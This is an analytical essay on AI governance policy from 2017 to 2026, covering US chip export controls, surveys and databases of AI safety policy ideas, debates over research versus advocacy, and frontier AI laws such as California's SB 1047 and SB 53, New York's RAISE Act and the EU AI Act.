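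To decide which chips to cover, the bureau used two measurements. One was how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, with a limit of 600 gigabytes a second. The other was its computing speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, with a limit of 4,800. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, performs 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers:

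624 × 8 = 4,992

It also exchanges data at 600 gigabytes a second, so it reached both limits and needed a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which computes as fast but exchanges data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The A800 was legal because the rule covered only chips that reached both limits. The bureau closed this gap a year later by dropping the data exchange limit. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own equipment controls during 2023.

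This history supports the case for starting and then adjusting. The first rule had a loophole, a company found it within weeks, and officials corrected it. The history also supports Clarke's warning about loopholes, since Chinese companies could buy nearly equivalent chips for most of a year.

The best evidence for a link between CSET and the rules is that some of its staff went to work in the White House. Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow at CSET, became the National Security Council's senior director for technology in 2021, and Khan joined him there as a director. Jason Matheny, who founded CSET and sat on the National Security Commission, held a senior White House technology post until mid-2022. So people who had studied chip controls in detail were working in the White House while the government prepared some. This makes it likely that they influenced the rules, but doesn't show how much.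 Officials also had their own reasons to act. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

The bureau publicly justified the rules on military grounds, citing weapons, supercomputers and surveillance in China. It did not write about AI systems escaping human control. The controls therefore show that a detailed proposal could become policy without agreement about transformative AI, because it also served an aim the government already had. They do not show that the government accepted the longtermist argument or that the policy serves longtermist aims.

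### Whether the controls reduce the risk

The argument for limiting Chinese developers' access to advanced chips is that building the most advanced AI takes a lot of computing power. If Chinese developers have fewer good chips, fewer organisations can build dangerous systems, and the leading developers have more time to make theirs safe. Chips are also physical objects that inspectors can count, which could help with any later agreement.

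Critics think the controls make China build its own chip industry sooner, after which the United States would have nothing to withhold. Chinese developers also have more reason to find methods that need less computing power, and these may spread to everyone. A government that sees another trying to hold it back may also be less willing to discuss safety. In *There Can Be No Winners in a US-China AI Arms Race* (2025), an essay for *MIT Technology Review*, Graylin and Triolo argued that the rivalry endangers both countries and that the two should cooperate.

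Both sides cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a model close to the best American ones in January 2025. Critics saw its success as proof that the export controls had failed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He noted that DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, including some that the rules did not yet cover, some that had arrived before a ban, and others that had probably been smuggled. He argued that future systems would need millions of chips, which would be much harder to smuggle than thousands. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the controls a failure and said that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent. Both men have a commercial interest in the dispute, since Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek and Huang's sells the chips.

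More facts about smuggling or Chinese factories would only partly settle whether the export controls help. Even if the controls give American companies an extra year's lead, the companies might use it to run safety tests or to build a more powerful system, and the controls do not require either. The benefit therefore depends on whether a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, a question Dafoe raised in 2018.

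The controls have also proved easier to loosen than Flynn's worry about path dependence would suggest. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licence applications for such chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The H200 scores about 15,800 on the measure the bureau used in 2022, more than three times the original limit. An agency can change its own rule without a vote in Congress, which makes it easier to correct a mistaken policy but also easier to abandon a sound one.

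## Whether ideas, agreement or advocates were scarce

People who complained that the field had no policy proposals could have meant any of four things. Perhaps nobody had any ideas. Perhaps people had plenty of ideas but hadn't worked them out in enough detail for an official to use. Specialists might have had detailed proposals but disagreed about which would do good. Or they might have agreed on some good proposals but had nobody to take them to a legislator.

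The remedy depends on which of these was scarce. A funder who thinks ideas are missing pays for research, while one who thinks good bills are being ignored pays for lobbyists. In Dafoe's bottleneck formula, progress equals the smallest of its inputs, so adding to any other input doesn't help. Suppose the field has 400 ideas, five finished bills that most specialists support, and enough advocates to promote ten. It can promote only five bills, even if it doubles the number of ideas or advocates. If lawyers then finish 15 more bills, the number of advocates becomes the limit. A diagnosis that was right in 2022 could therefore be wrong three years later.

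### Ideas in private documents

In mid-2022 Abi Olvera began collecting AI policy ideas with Rethink Priorities, a think tank that does research for funders and other organisations. By early 2023 Olvera had 443. Most were policies that the United States might adopt within five to ten years to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from AI. Some came from public reports, but many came from private Google Docs, letters, conversations, and GCR Policy, a group that kept its own database of policies on global catastrophic risks.

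Michael Aird, who helped to lead Rethink Priorities' AI governance team, found it strange that nobody had put these ideas in one place before. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*, a 2023 podcast interview, he explained that the field was so small that no one had got round to it. A columnist such as Yglesias could have searched hard in 2022 and missed most of the ideas, because the people who had them had not published them.

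The total of 443 overstates the supply somewhat. Olvera left in some near-duplicates where the wording or the source differed. One of her two largest sources was a list of broad goals from a Rethink Priorities survey, and a goal such as better coordination between AI companies is not yet a policy. She also warned that some entries might do more harm than good. Even if only a quarter of the entries were distinct and sensible, the field still had more than 100 ideas.

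Olvera gave the ideas loose ratings, from very low to very high, on four measures:

- **Impact:** how much good the policy might do.
- **Confidence:** how sure the rater was about the impact rating.
- **Feasibility:** how well someone could put the policy into effect.
- **Specificity:** how clear and detailed the idea was as its source presented it.

Some ratings came from an idea's author or from GCR Policy, and Olvera supplied others, sometimes by guessing what the author would have said. She made most of the choices alone and said that most of the ratings were quick and were not based on expertise or careful analysis. The raters also used "confidence" differently. GCR Policy mostly meant confidence that an idea was good, so in principle it would give a clearly useless idea a low score, while Olvera would give the same idea a high score because she was sure it was useless.

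None of the database's four measures covered possible harm, so a licensing law that might do great good or great damage could get the same low impact rating as a harmless leaflet. The database was therefore least useful for judging whether a goal would help or hurt, the question that troubled Muehlhauser most.

GCR Policy's public database accepted only ideas that came from a public report, had high ratings for impact and confidence, and had medium to high ratings for feasibility and specificity. Only "a few" ideas from Olvera's collection were in it. Her guide to the database does not give the number of ideas that were detailed enough to use, and "a few" is a weak estimate because the criteria would also have excluded a detailed idea in a private document. Olvera set up a separate view for researchers with promising ideas that still lacked detail or certainty, so she evidently expected to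 have a good number of them.

Olvera shared the list mainly with people already working on catastrophic risks from AI, and contributors could restrict their most sensitive ideas to Rethink Priorities' staff and fewer than ten others. She was concerned about privacy, public relations, and outsiders acting on ideas that few specialists supported. When a reader asked why the database was not public, the reply was that contributors would not have shared unfinished ideas publicly. This is a fair reason. Outsiders could still use GCR Policy's public database, but an aide would have found only a few of the ideas Olvera had collected there.

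### What the ideas lacked

Someone from the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group that lobbied in Washington for AI safety laws, gave an example of the missing detail in a 2025 series of forum posts. A typical researcher writes that the government could require the owners of advanced AI chips to register their location. A usable version would have the Department of Energy hire three full-time staff to collect and analyse annual reports on the location of every Nvidia A100 and H100 chip. The added detail lets a senator ask what three salaries cost, or whether another department would do the job better, when the first version leaves little to ask except what it means.

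The advocate listed eleven policies that, as far as they knew, nobody had fully worked out. One was the Windfall Clause, a profit-sharing scheme researchers proposed in 2020. The original paper suggested what share a company should give away at each level of profit, but five years later the advocate knew of no draft that a company could add to its charter. Researchers had also praised compulsory insurance for AI developers. CAIP supported it too, but never settled to its own satisfaction how much cover a developer should carry, how large the deductible could be, or who would pay if one huge claim bankrupted the insurer.

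CAIP learned some of what was missing by writing its own bill. Congressional staff kept asking which department should run the office it proposed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which seemed an obvious home, does not regulate companies, and CAIP learned from talking to its staff that the agency did not want to enforce safety rules. CAIP concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office. A researcher who relied on published papers would probably not have discovered the agency's reluctance, since agencies seldom publish which responsibilities they would refuse.

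The list dates from 2025, but several of its ideas were older, so the details must have been missing in 2022 too. CSET's work on chipmaking equipment and the National Security Commission's draft laws were exceptions. Both were detailed, and both served aims that officials already had. Details were scarcest for policies meant mainly to prevent a catastrophe from much more advanced AI.

Judging whether a policy is good also requires detail. A compulsory insurance law with a low limit could make a developer more reckless, because the insurer would pay for ordinary accidents and nobody could make the developer pay for an enormous one. With a high limit, and an insurer that inspects its customers, the same idea might make developers more careful. Two specialists arguing about insurance in general may have different laws in mind. Some of the field's uncertainty about whether policies would help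 or harm may have persisted because people were judging ideas too vague to have a definite effect.

### The survey of 2022

Rethink Priorities also tried to measure agreement. In October and November 2022 it sent a survey to 229 people it believed knew about longtermist AI governance, and 107 replied. Open Philanthropy commissioned the work. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* says the survey was meant to help with the lack of strategic clarity, and cites Muehlhauser's posts on that problem.

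The survey covered 53 intermediate goals. As Aird recalled the question, respondents said how excited or worried they would be if Open Philanthropy spent $5 million a year on a goal for at least five years. They answered on a scale from −3 to 3 and also said how likely it was that more research or debate would change their answer. Other questions covered the size of the risk, the likely date of transformative AI, and each person's "theory of victory", meaning their overall plan for getting humanity safely through the arrival of transformative AI.

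Aird named several goals that were among the most popular on average:

- Make very large clusters of AI chips more secure and easier to monitor, worldwide.
- Convince more people in the leading AI companies of democratic countries that advanced AI poses massive threats.
- Increase American or British government spending on security features in AI chips.
- Improve coordination between the leading AI companies.
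- Reduce the chance of conflict between great powers.

The goals ranked in roughly the top 15 included more government spending on AI safety research, greater liability for companies whose AI products cause harm, better records of AI accidents, and a habit among researchers of not always publishing everything at once. People were much less keen on more American or British government spending on AI research in general. The other unpopular goals mostly seemed irrelevant to extreme risks or likely to speed up AI. Rethink Priorities had expected some of them to do badly, and included them partly because some people were pursuing them.

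These results show the field moving some way towards answers to two questions that Flynn had considered unanswerable in 2017. He did not know whether governments should spend more on AI research, and in 2022 the average respondent thought that a funder should not promote an increase. He also did not know whether developers should be strictly liable for accidents, and respondents now liked the idea of greater liability, although greater liability need not be strict. They would presumably have rated the National Security Commission's plan to double non-defence spending on AI research every year poorly.

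### How much people disagreed

The standard deviation of the scores for each goal averaged about 1.3 points, roughly the difference between being a little excited and moderately excited about a goal. Aird thought this suggested a fair amount of consensus, though his own impression from working in the field was of more disagreement. On average, respondents rated the firmness of their answers near the middle of the scale, so many of them thought further research could change their minds.

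The spread also gives a rough idea of how many people expected a goal to do harm. Suppose that the answers for each goal follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.3, and count every score of −1 or lower as a sign that the person was worried. The share of worried people then depends on the goal's average score:

| Average score | Share worried |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 3 per cent |
| 1 | about 12 per cent |
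| 0 | about 35 per cent |

These estimates come from the average spread, and the true share for a particular goal could be quite different. But they suggest that only a small minority may have opposed a popular goal. This is more hopeful than Muehlhauser's 2021 account of the disagreement among veterans.

The contrast should not be overstated, because the question concerned careful spending by Open Philanthropy. Aird thought respondents would be more worried if other people pursued the same goals, and that every goal on the list could plausibly do harm. Someone could support a foundation spending $5 million a year on chip security and still fear the law that Congress might write on the subject.

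A single scale from worry to excitement also can't distinguish a person who thinks a goal is useless from one who thinks it is equally likely to help or harm, since both could answer 0. An official would want to know which view a person holds, because a useless law wastes time and a risky one can cause damage.

Rethink Priorities chose the 229 people it asked, and more than half of them did not reply. Clarke had guessed that year that about 60 people worked on longtermist AI governance, so unless his guess was far too low, most of those asked must have had other main work. They were also unusually concerned about existential risk, so their agreement is weak evidence that a finance ministry or a trade union would accept the same goals. The survey left out general efforts to build up the field and most work on forecasting, and it came just before ChatGPT. A member of the survey team later warned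 that the survey's list might seem to have odd omissions, because events had since created new chances to influence policy.

A critic on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, thought a survey was no substitute for careful reasoning backwards from the desired outcome when working out which goals are worth pursuing. He is right that 107 people can all be wrong, but asking specialists is probably the best way to find out the narrower matter of whether they agreed.

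The survey also gives some evidence about ideas. Rethink Priorities asked people to rate a list of goals and suggest their own. Several proposed outside organisations to audit AI companies or their models, and others wanted to slow the progress of AI capabilities or help policymakers make good decisions. According to Aird, these suggestions were usually vaguer than the goals on the list. The question asked for goals, not draft bills, but the suggestion to help policymakers make good decisions is close to what visitors used to tell Tom Kalil.

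Even these results reached few people at first. When the survey was announced in March 2023, readers had to ask for access to the folder of findings. In July, Rethink Priorities opened it to anyone with the link, partly because so many people had asked that it had reached its limit on individual users.

A second survey soon found much stronger agreement on a different subject. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 things that leading AI developers might do, and 51 replied. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* reported overwhelming support for assessing risks before releasing a system, testing it for dangerous capabilities, having outsiders audit it and restricting unsafe uses. Ben Garfinkel, who had told Flynn in 2017 that nobody could yet sort policies by scenario, was one of the researchers. The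 two surveys can't show that agreement grew, because the questions and the people differed. It is also easier to agree that a company should test its product than to agree on a law requiring it to.

### Why agreement on goals did not produce a plan

People can support many of the same goals and still disagree about the field's direction. Aird gave the American chip controls of October 2022 as an example. Some people hoped that the United States and its allies would use their power to prevent unsafe AI development everywhere. The controls probably helped that plan by keeping more of the ability to build advanced AI in the West. Others hoped for an international inspection system that included China, which the controls probably made harder to achieve by raising tensions. Aird added that the controls might instead give the United States more leverage to bring China into such a system.

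Research on how to tell where AI chips are and what they are doing would help with both plans. This may be one reason monitoring large clusters of chips was so popular in the survey. Goals like this are a good place to start when the overall plan is uncertain, but they leave harder choices for later, such as what a government should do when it finds a dangerous cluster.

Maas (2022), in *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, set out to map the wider disagreement. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in law and AI governance, described 14 views of what the field should do and left a fifteenth place for any view he had not thought of. Several match the positions that people had been arguing for since 2017:

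- **Exploratory:** people know too little to act safely, so they should do research first. This was close to Flynn's position.
- **Network-building:** build a large and talented community that is ready to advise decision-makers at a future "crunch time". Much of the career advice followed this view.
- **Environment-shaping:** improve institutions and norms so that good decisions are more likely later. Weeatquince's goal of well-equipped decision-makers belongs here.

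Supporters of three other views all favoured regulation, but each view would have led to a different bill. The anticipatory view was that governments should adopt policies now that are explicitly designed for future transformative AI. The path-setting view was that they should regulate present-day AI in ways that set good precedents. The adaptation-enabling view was that they should above all keep any new institution flexible. An aide who consulted one supporter of each might have been told to write rules for systems that did not exist yet, to start with face recognition, and to give an agency broad power to change its own rules.

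The other views on the map differed much more. Some people wanted to pick one developer to support in a race to build advanced AI safely, and others wanted a joint project that would make a race unnecessary. Maas also included the views that the world should delay advanced AI or never build it, that nothing good would happen without fundamental changes to society, and that other dangers deserved more attention.

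One reader replied that he identified with ten of the perspectives and that the field should do more or less all of them. Maas agreed that a mixture was probably best while so much was uncertain, and he tentatively favored a mixture of six. But he pointed out that some of the approaches conflict. The anticipatory approach means talking openly to policymakers about AI as capable as people. Some of those who wanted to build networks or set precedents preferred to avoid the subject, so the field could fund both approaches but couldn't follow both with the same policymaker.

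If transformative AI was extremely close and the chance of making it safe was reasonably good, Maas would also shift his mixture toward policies written explicitly for it and technical work on the first such system. If that chance was extremely low, he would try to delay or prevent it. Much of the disagreement he described was therefore about when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Better drafting could not settle those questions, though it might have shown that some bills were worth passing either way.

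His map shows the range of views, not how many people held each one. It would look the same if 90 per cent of the field shared one view and the rest were split among the others. Rethink Priorities' survey is better evidence of how common disagreement was, and it suggests that people agreed more about particular goals than about the overall plan.

### The case for more advocates

By 2025 the CAIP advocate thought the field had more than enough research. They estimated that three people researched American AI governance for every one who promoted policies, and thought the ratio should be reversed. They considered the main problem well understood. An AI company keeps most of the profit from releasing a product early, while the public bears most of the harm if the product is dangerous. They thought changing this required political effort more than another paper, so they wanted funders to move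 money and jobs from research to advocacy.

They had a clear interest in the conclusion, since CAIP itself was first on their list of organisations to fund. But they also knew from experience which meetings the groups were missing for lack of staff, and the argument doesn't depend on trusting what they say about CAIP.

Their case that the policies were good enough rested partly on a calculation. Complying with CAIP's proposed rules would cost the industry about $1 billion a year, and running them would cost the government about $60 million. If a human life is worth $1 million, then a 0.1 per cent chance of preventing a billion deaths is worth:

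0.001 × 1,000,000,000 × $1,000,000 = $1 trillion

On these figures, the law would be worth its annual cost even if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by only about one in a million, so the cost of compliance is a weak objection. But a law that raised the chance by one in a million would do equally large damage. People had held back because they were unsure which effect a law would have, and the calculation doesn't resolve that uncertainty.

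The advocate tried to answer that worry separately. They thought it very unlikely that companies would move abroad to escape modest rules, because companies already put up with high rents and taxes to stay where their staff live. They did not expect a $1 million audit to drive out a developer that could spend $1 billion on computing power. They also argued that if the rules became outdated, the public would still have had some protection in the meantime. These answers are reasonable for moderate rules such as audits and whistleblower protection, but less convincing for stricter rules, which would give companies more reason to leave or seek special treatment.

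They also argued that waiting would not make the politics easier. Four large technology companies together employed 299 federal lobbyists, and would notice any serious bill whenever someone introduced it. Advocates learn mainly by doing the work, so a field that spends ten years on research will begin its first campaign with inexperienced people. Clarke had classed advocacy as a separate kind of work in 2022, but few in the field had done much of it. Aird was surprised by how much interest in public advocacy the survey found that year, because the approach was still quite new.

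Money may explain part of the shortage. American tax law let the charities that paid for most of the research spend only a little on direct lobbying, although they could publish research that argued for a position. Experienced lobbyists also tend to have families and mortgages, and to want a longer commitment than the six- or twelve-month grants that many young researchers accept. A funder offering such short grants could easily fill a research fellowship but fail to hire anyone with experience of getting a bill passed.

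Aird had worried that if people in effective altruism, who were mostly young and left-leaning, rushed into public advocacy, AI risk would look like a left-wing cause and the right would oppose it. Bad policies and careless slogans might also be hard to undo. The CAIP advocate agreed that partisanship was a danger but thought that about four hours of training would stop most people from making obvious mistakes. Groups could also hire from both parties and support only bills with sponsors from each. Those precautions seem sensible, though training advocates would not stop opponents from making the issue partisan if that helped them.

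A reader of the 2025 posts raised a more basic objection. He thought that the field ought to propose far more policies than it drafts, because only a few will turn out to be very valuable and some will prove harmful or impractical. He then went through most of the eleven neglected policies and gave quick opinions, with the warning that he was not a policy professional. He thought three were clearly good and important:

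- A promise by the government not to prosecute AI companies under competition law for agreeing on minimum safety standards.
- A hotline between governments for AI emergencies.
- Monitoring of large amounts of computing power.

He could not tell whether easier visas for AI researchers, compulsory insurance, or a boycott of companies that make autonomous weapons would help or harm. His doubts about visas concerned espionage. One reader's quick opinions are not strong evidence, but they show that someone who followed the subject closely in 2025 could still be unsure whether several familiar policies would do good or harm.

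The advocate didn't mind having five or ten times as many ideas as drafts, but objected to spending five or ten times as long on the ideas, since drafting is slower. The reader also asked whether any organisation specialised in turning general proposals into legislation. The advocate knew of none and called this one of the gaps they were trying to point out. That answer suggests the field needed more people to draft laws as well as more people to promote them. CAIP had to do both the drafting and the promotion itself.

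### From 2022 to the present

The evidence for 2022 points most clearly to a shortage of detailed proposals. Hundreds of ideas existed, though many were in private documents, and specialists agreed on a fair number of goals. Advocates were also scarce, but a lobbyist who joined the field that year would often have had to write a bill before lobbying for it.

Disagreement helped cause the shortage of detail. Drafting a law takes months, and few people would spend them on a policy that half their colleagues might think harmful. Without a draft, those colleagues kept judging the idea in general terms. Someone could have broken this cycle by drafting two or three policies for a popular goal, such as monitoring large clusters of chips, and asking the same specialists to compare them. The survey showed which goals were popular, but most people didn't see the results until 2023.

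Ideas are now abundant. When the American government asked for advice on its AI plan in 2025, it received 10,068 submissions. Digital Government Hub's *AI Action Plan Database* (2025) lists more than 4,700 policy recommendations from them. This figure is not comparable with Olvera's 443, because many of the recommendations have nothing to do with catastrophic risk and the database used AI to extract them. But an aide today is more likely to have trouble choosing between suggestions than finding one.

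It is harder to say whether the field now lacks drafters more than advocates. The 2025 estimate of three researchers for every advocate comes from one person with a stake in the question, who also reported shortages of both. Rethink Priorities has since commissioned a review of where money and talent in AI safety are concentrated. Dickens's *AI safety landscape and strategic gap* covered 34 areas of work and identified 77 organisations, more than the number of people Clarke had counted, though Clarke counted only those in longtermist governance. Coefficient Giving's 2026 figure of more than $1 billion doesn't separate research from advocacy either, but it makes a general lack of money a less likely explanation than it was for a small group such as weeatquince's in 2021.

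Disagreement seems to have narrowed, though Berger and Oehlsen still found plenty in 2025. For moderate measures such as outside audits, the larger obstacles now seem to be drafting them and winning political support. Uncertainty about whether a policy would help is still a good reason for caution with stricter measures, such as a law that stops a company from training its next system.

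## Whether waiting paid: the proposals made from 2023 on and what became of them

In February 2023, about three months after ChatGPT's release, Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, was still advising governments to hold back. In *How major governments can help with the most important century* (Karnofsky, 2023), he wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, that he was nervous about most of the ways governments could get involved in AI. He thought people still knew very little about what the important situations would look like, and that governments find it much harder than companies to drop a rule that no longer makes sense.

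Karnofsky also feared that governments leaned too far towards what he called the competition frame, in which the aim is to build powerful AI before other countries do. In the caution frame, AI could endanger everyone at once, so countries should consider slowing down and cooperating. People who think in one frame often find the other's policies harmful.

He therefore suggested steps that were unlikely to backfire. Governments could fund alignment research through their existing science and defence agencies, hire officials who took the worst dangers seriously, get to know the leading developers and help protect them from theft. They could also find out how far other countries had got. A government would need to know if a rival was close to deploying something dangerous, and knowing that none was could prevent a panicky race. An aide could have taken the research funding proposal to a budget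 committee, but most of his other suggestions were advice on how to prepare.

### Twelve ideas, seven weeks later

Karnofsky's colleague Muehlhauser was more forthcoming in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, published on 17 April (Muehlhauser 2023). He had said in 2021 that it was hard to know which intermediate goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome, but he now wrote that "much has changed since then." Several of his twelve proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day.

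- Control the export of frontier models.
- Require security features on the most advanced chips.
- Track those chips, and require a licence to assemble large clusters of them.
- Require a licence to develop a frontier model.
- Require strong protection against the theft of frontier models.
- Require safety tests, some of them by an independent auditor.
- Fund particular kinds of AI safety research.
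- Fund research on defending computer systems.
- Let developers cooperate on safety without breaking competition law.
- Require developers to report certain AI incidents.
- Clarify when developers are liable for harm.
- Create ways to shut down large clusters quickly.

He warned that the list gave his own opinions and not his employer's, that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny, and that any of them might do more harm than good. As far as he knew, nobody had worked out any of them in enough detail to carry out, although experts had begun drafting details for most. A senator's aide who read the post would have known what to ask a specialist about, but would still have needed someone to draft a bill.

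### What had changed since 2021

Muehlhauser did not explain what had changed, but his post indicates that research had reversed his view on at least one subject. A year earlier he had weakly favoured subsidies for American chip factories and AI research. Recent analyses had led him to expect, again weakly, that such policies would do harm by bringing transformative AI sooner. Flynn had hoped that research would change views on whether a goal was good or bad. In this case it did, but it removed a policy from the list instead of adding one.

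Progress in AI had also made rules easier to write. In 2017 nobody could say which systems a licence should cover. By 2023 a few companies were training the most capable models on thousands of specialised chips over several months, so a legislator could define these models by the amount of computation used in training. Muehlhauser suggested a threshold of this kind for export controls.

The clearest clue is public attention. He wrote that he was sharing his opinions because many people had been asking him for policy ideas after the recent advances.

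His standard seems to have been lower too. In 2021 he had looked for goals that would clearly help, and now he listed ones that he tentatively thought would help in expectation. A bill with a 60 per cent chance of doing good and a 40 per cent chance of doing equal harm meets only the second standard. He added that many experts opposed each idea, so he was no longer waiting for anything like a consensus. Attention and a lower standard explain the timing of the post better than a research breakthrough, since he reported none.

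The economist Tyler Cowen accepted some of Muehlhauser's ideas, if officials applied them liberally, but disliked others. In Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023), he objected that security features on chips could lead to general surveillance of computers and would drive activity underground. He also asked why a list of so many regulations left existing government support for AI research alone. Muehlhauser had not proposed ending existing subsidies, though he had addressed new ones in a footnote.

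### Which ideas were new

The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that had just called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) five days before Muehlhauser's post. Five of its seven recommendations overlap with Muehlhauser's: outside audits, control over access to computing power, liability, measures against leaks, and funding for safety research. The other two are national AI agencies and standards for identifying content made by AI.

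The institute was often bolder. It wanted developers of general-purpose AI to be strictly liable for harm. Flynn had treated that as an open question, and Muehlhauser asked only for clearer liability. The institute and Muehlhauser also disagreed about public computing power for researchers. The institute would accept national AI laboratories if at least a quarter of their resources went to safety. Muehlhauser guessed that a national research cloud would be unhelpful because it would speed up AI research and allow more people to train dangerous models.

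The Future of Life Institute said its recommendations largely reflected a broader consensus among AI policy experts. That is hard to reconcile with Muehlhauser's remark about how many experts opposed each of his ideas, since his list and the institute's had much in common. The institute and Muehlhauser may have had different experts in mind, or the experts may have agreed on headings such as "liability" but disagreed about what the law should be.

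Few of the ideas were new. Muehlhauser said none of his were original. In its footnotes, the institute traces its proposal for an agency to an article by the economist Anton Korinek in December 2021, its audits partly to the EU's draft AI Act, and its monitoring of computing power to a submission to the British government in August 2022. *AI policy ideas*, a reading list from 2023, includes papers from 2019 on liability, 2020 on trade controls for AI and 2021 on competition law. The most recent contribution had appeared only the month before. It was a detailed scheme by the Harvard researcher Yonadav Shavit for checking on large training runs through the chips themselves.

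Someone could therefore have published most of either list in 2021. By 2023, the technical detail was better, especially on computing power, and a senior grantmaker was willing to put his name to the ideas.

### From lists to laws

Policymakers in Washington now wanted proposals. In June 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer promised prompt legislation. An article that The Lowdown Blog (2023) reposted in August said political leaders had decided to act but did not know what to do. Their proposals tended to be broad ideas or requests for more study. Senators then held nine forums to hear from experts, according to the Manhattan Institute's *A Playbook for AI Policy*.

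President Biden acted first, with an executive order on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act to make developers notify the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and report how they protected the model from theft and what their safety tests had found. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. By then, few models, if any, had crossed the threshold.

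The European Union had started much earlier, when the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The proposed rules depended mainly on what a system was for, such as hiring or policing. This suited general-purpose models badly, because one model can be used for both. National governments and the European Parliament added duties for such models, and reached agreement in December 2023. Those duties began to apply in August 2025, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

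In California, State Senator Scott Wiener published an outline in September 2023 to collect comments and introduced a full bill, SB 1047, the following February. It covered models that crossed the 10²⁶ threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous and that the bill's requirements didn't depend on whether a system was used in risky settings. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their report for SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

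New York also narrowed its RAISE Act. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she complained that the legislature's text imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that she had threatened to replace the whole text with California's law or veto it. The bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that used much of California's wording but kept some of his own provisions.

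Hochul's complaint resembles Kalil's about his White House visitors, but industry lobbying also influenced the bill. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to pressure from technology companies and the sponsors' competing wish for stronger rules. A governor who wants to weaken a bill may find vagueness a convenient objection, and a more precise draft would have given Hochul less to object to.

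| Measure | Who drafted it | What it requires of developers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Biden White House | Reports on large training runs and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | EU institutions, as additions to the AI Act | Safety tests, risk reduction and incident reports for the most powerful models | Applying since August 2025 |
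| California SB 1047 | Wiener, with advocacy groups | Safety plan, shutdown ability, annual audit and incident reports | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Wiener, using an expert report | Published safety framework, incident reports and whistleblower protection | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Bores and colleagues, later the governor's office | Registration, published safety framework and incident reports | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
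| Illinois SB 315 | State legislators | Duties like California's, plus independent audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

A draft can be worth writing even if the first attempt to pass it fails, because later measures can reuse its text. The 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's order reappeared in SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and it is also in the FRONTIER Act, now before the US House of Representatives. Wiener reused parts of SB 1047 in SB 53, and New York then borrowed from SB 53.

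Congress might still override the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, and that President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws that December. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, then wrote the FRONTIER Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group thought their June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

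Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that it would not override stricter state laws. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but a Republican president can still veto what they pass.

### Safety tests and audits

Brundage's 2020 report on checking developers' claims included outside audits three years before both 2023 lists did. Governments first tried the idea on a voluntary basis. In November 2023, Britain and the United States set up public institutes to test advanced models, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to models before release.

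Compulsory tests came next, in the EU, which requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Compulsory audits have made less progress. SB 1047 would have required them but did not become law, and SB 53 does not require them. Illinois will require audits, which The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes as checks on safety compliance.

A compliance audit usually checks whether a company has kept its own promises. If a developer's framework includes a promise to test for help with making biological weapons before each release, the auditor can confirm that the test took place but may have no duty to judge whether it was rigorous enough. A developer that promises little can therefore pass easily. Muehlhauser had wanted an independent auditor to take part in the evaluation itself, which is more demanding and requires people who know how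 to test a model.

New York may also be able to judge the companies' promises. According to The Paypers, the state has opened a research centre, funded with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced systems independently and help a new state office review the companies' frameworks.

### Licences

Licensing has advanced least. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency license the most capable models. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included a licensing body in an outline that September, but Congress did not enact it. None of the measures in the table requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model.

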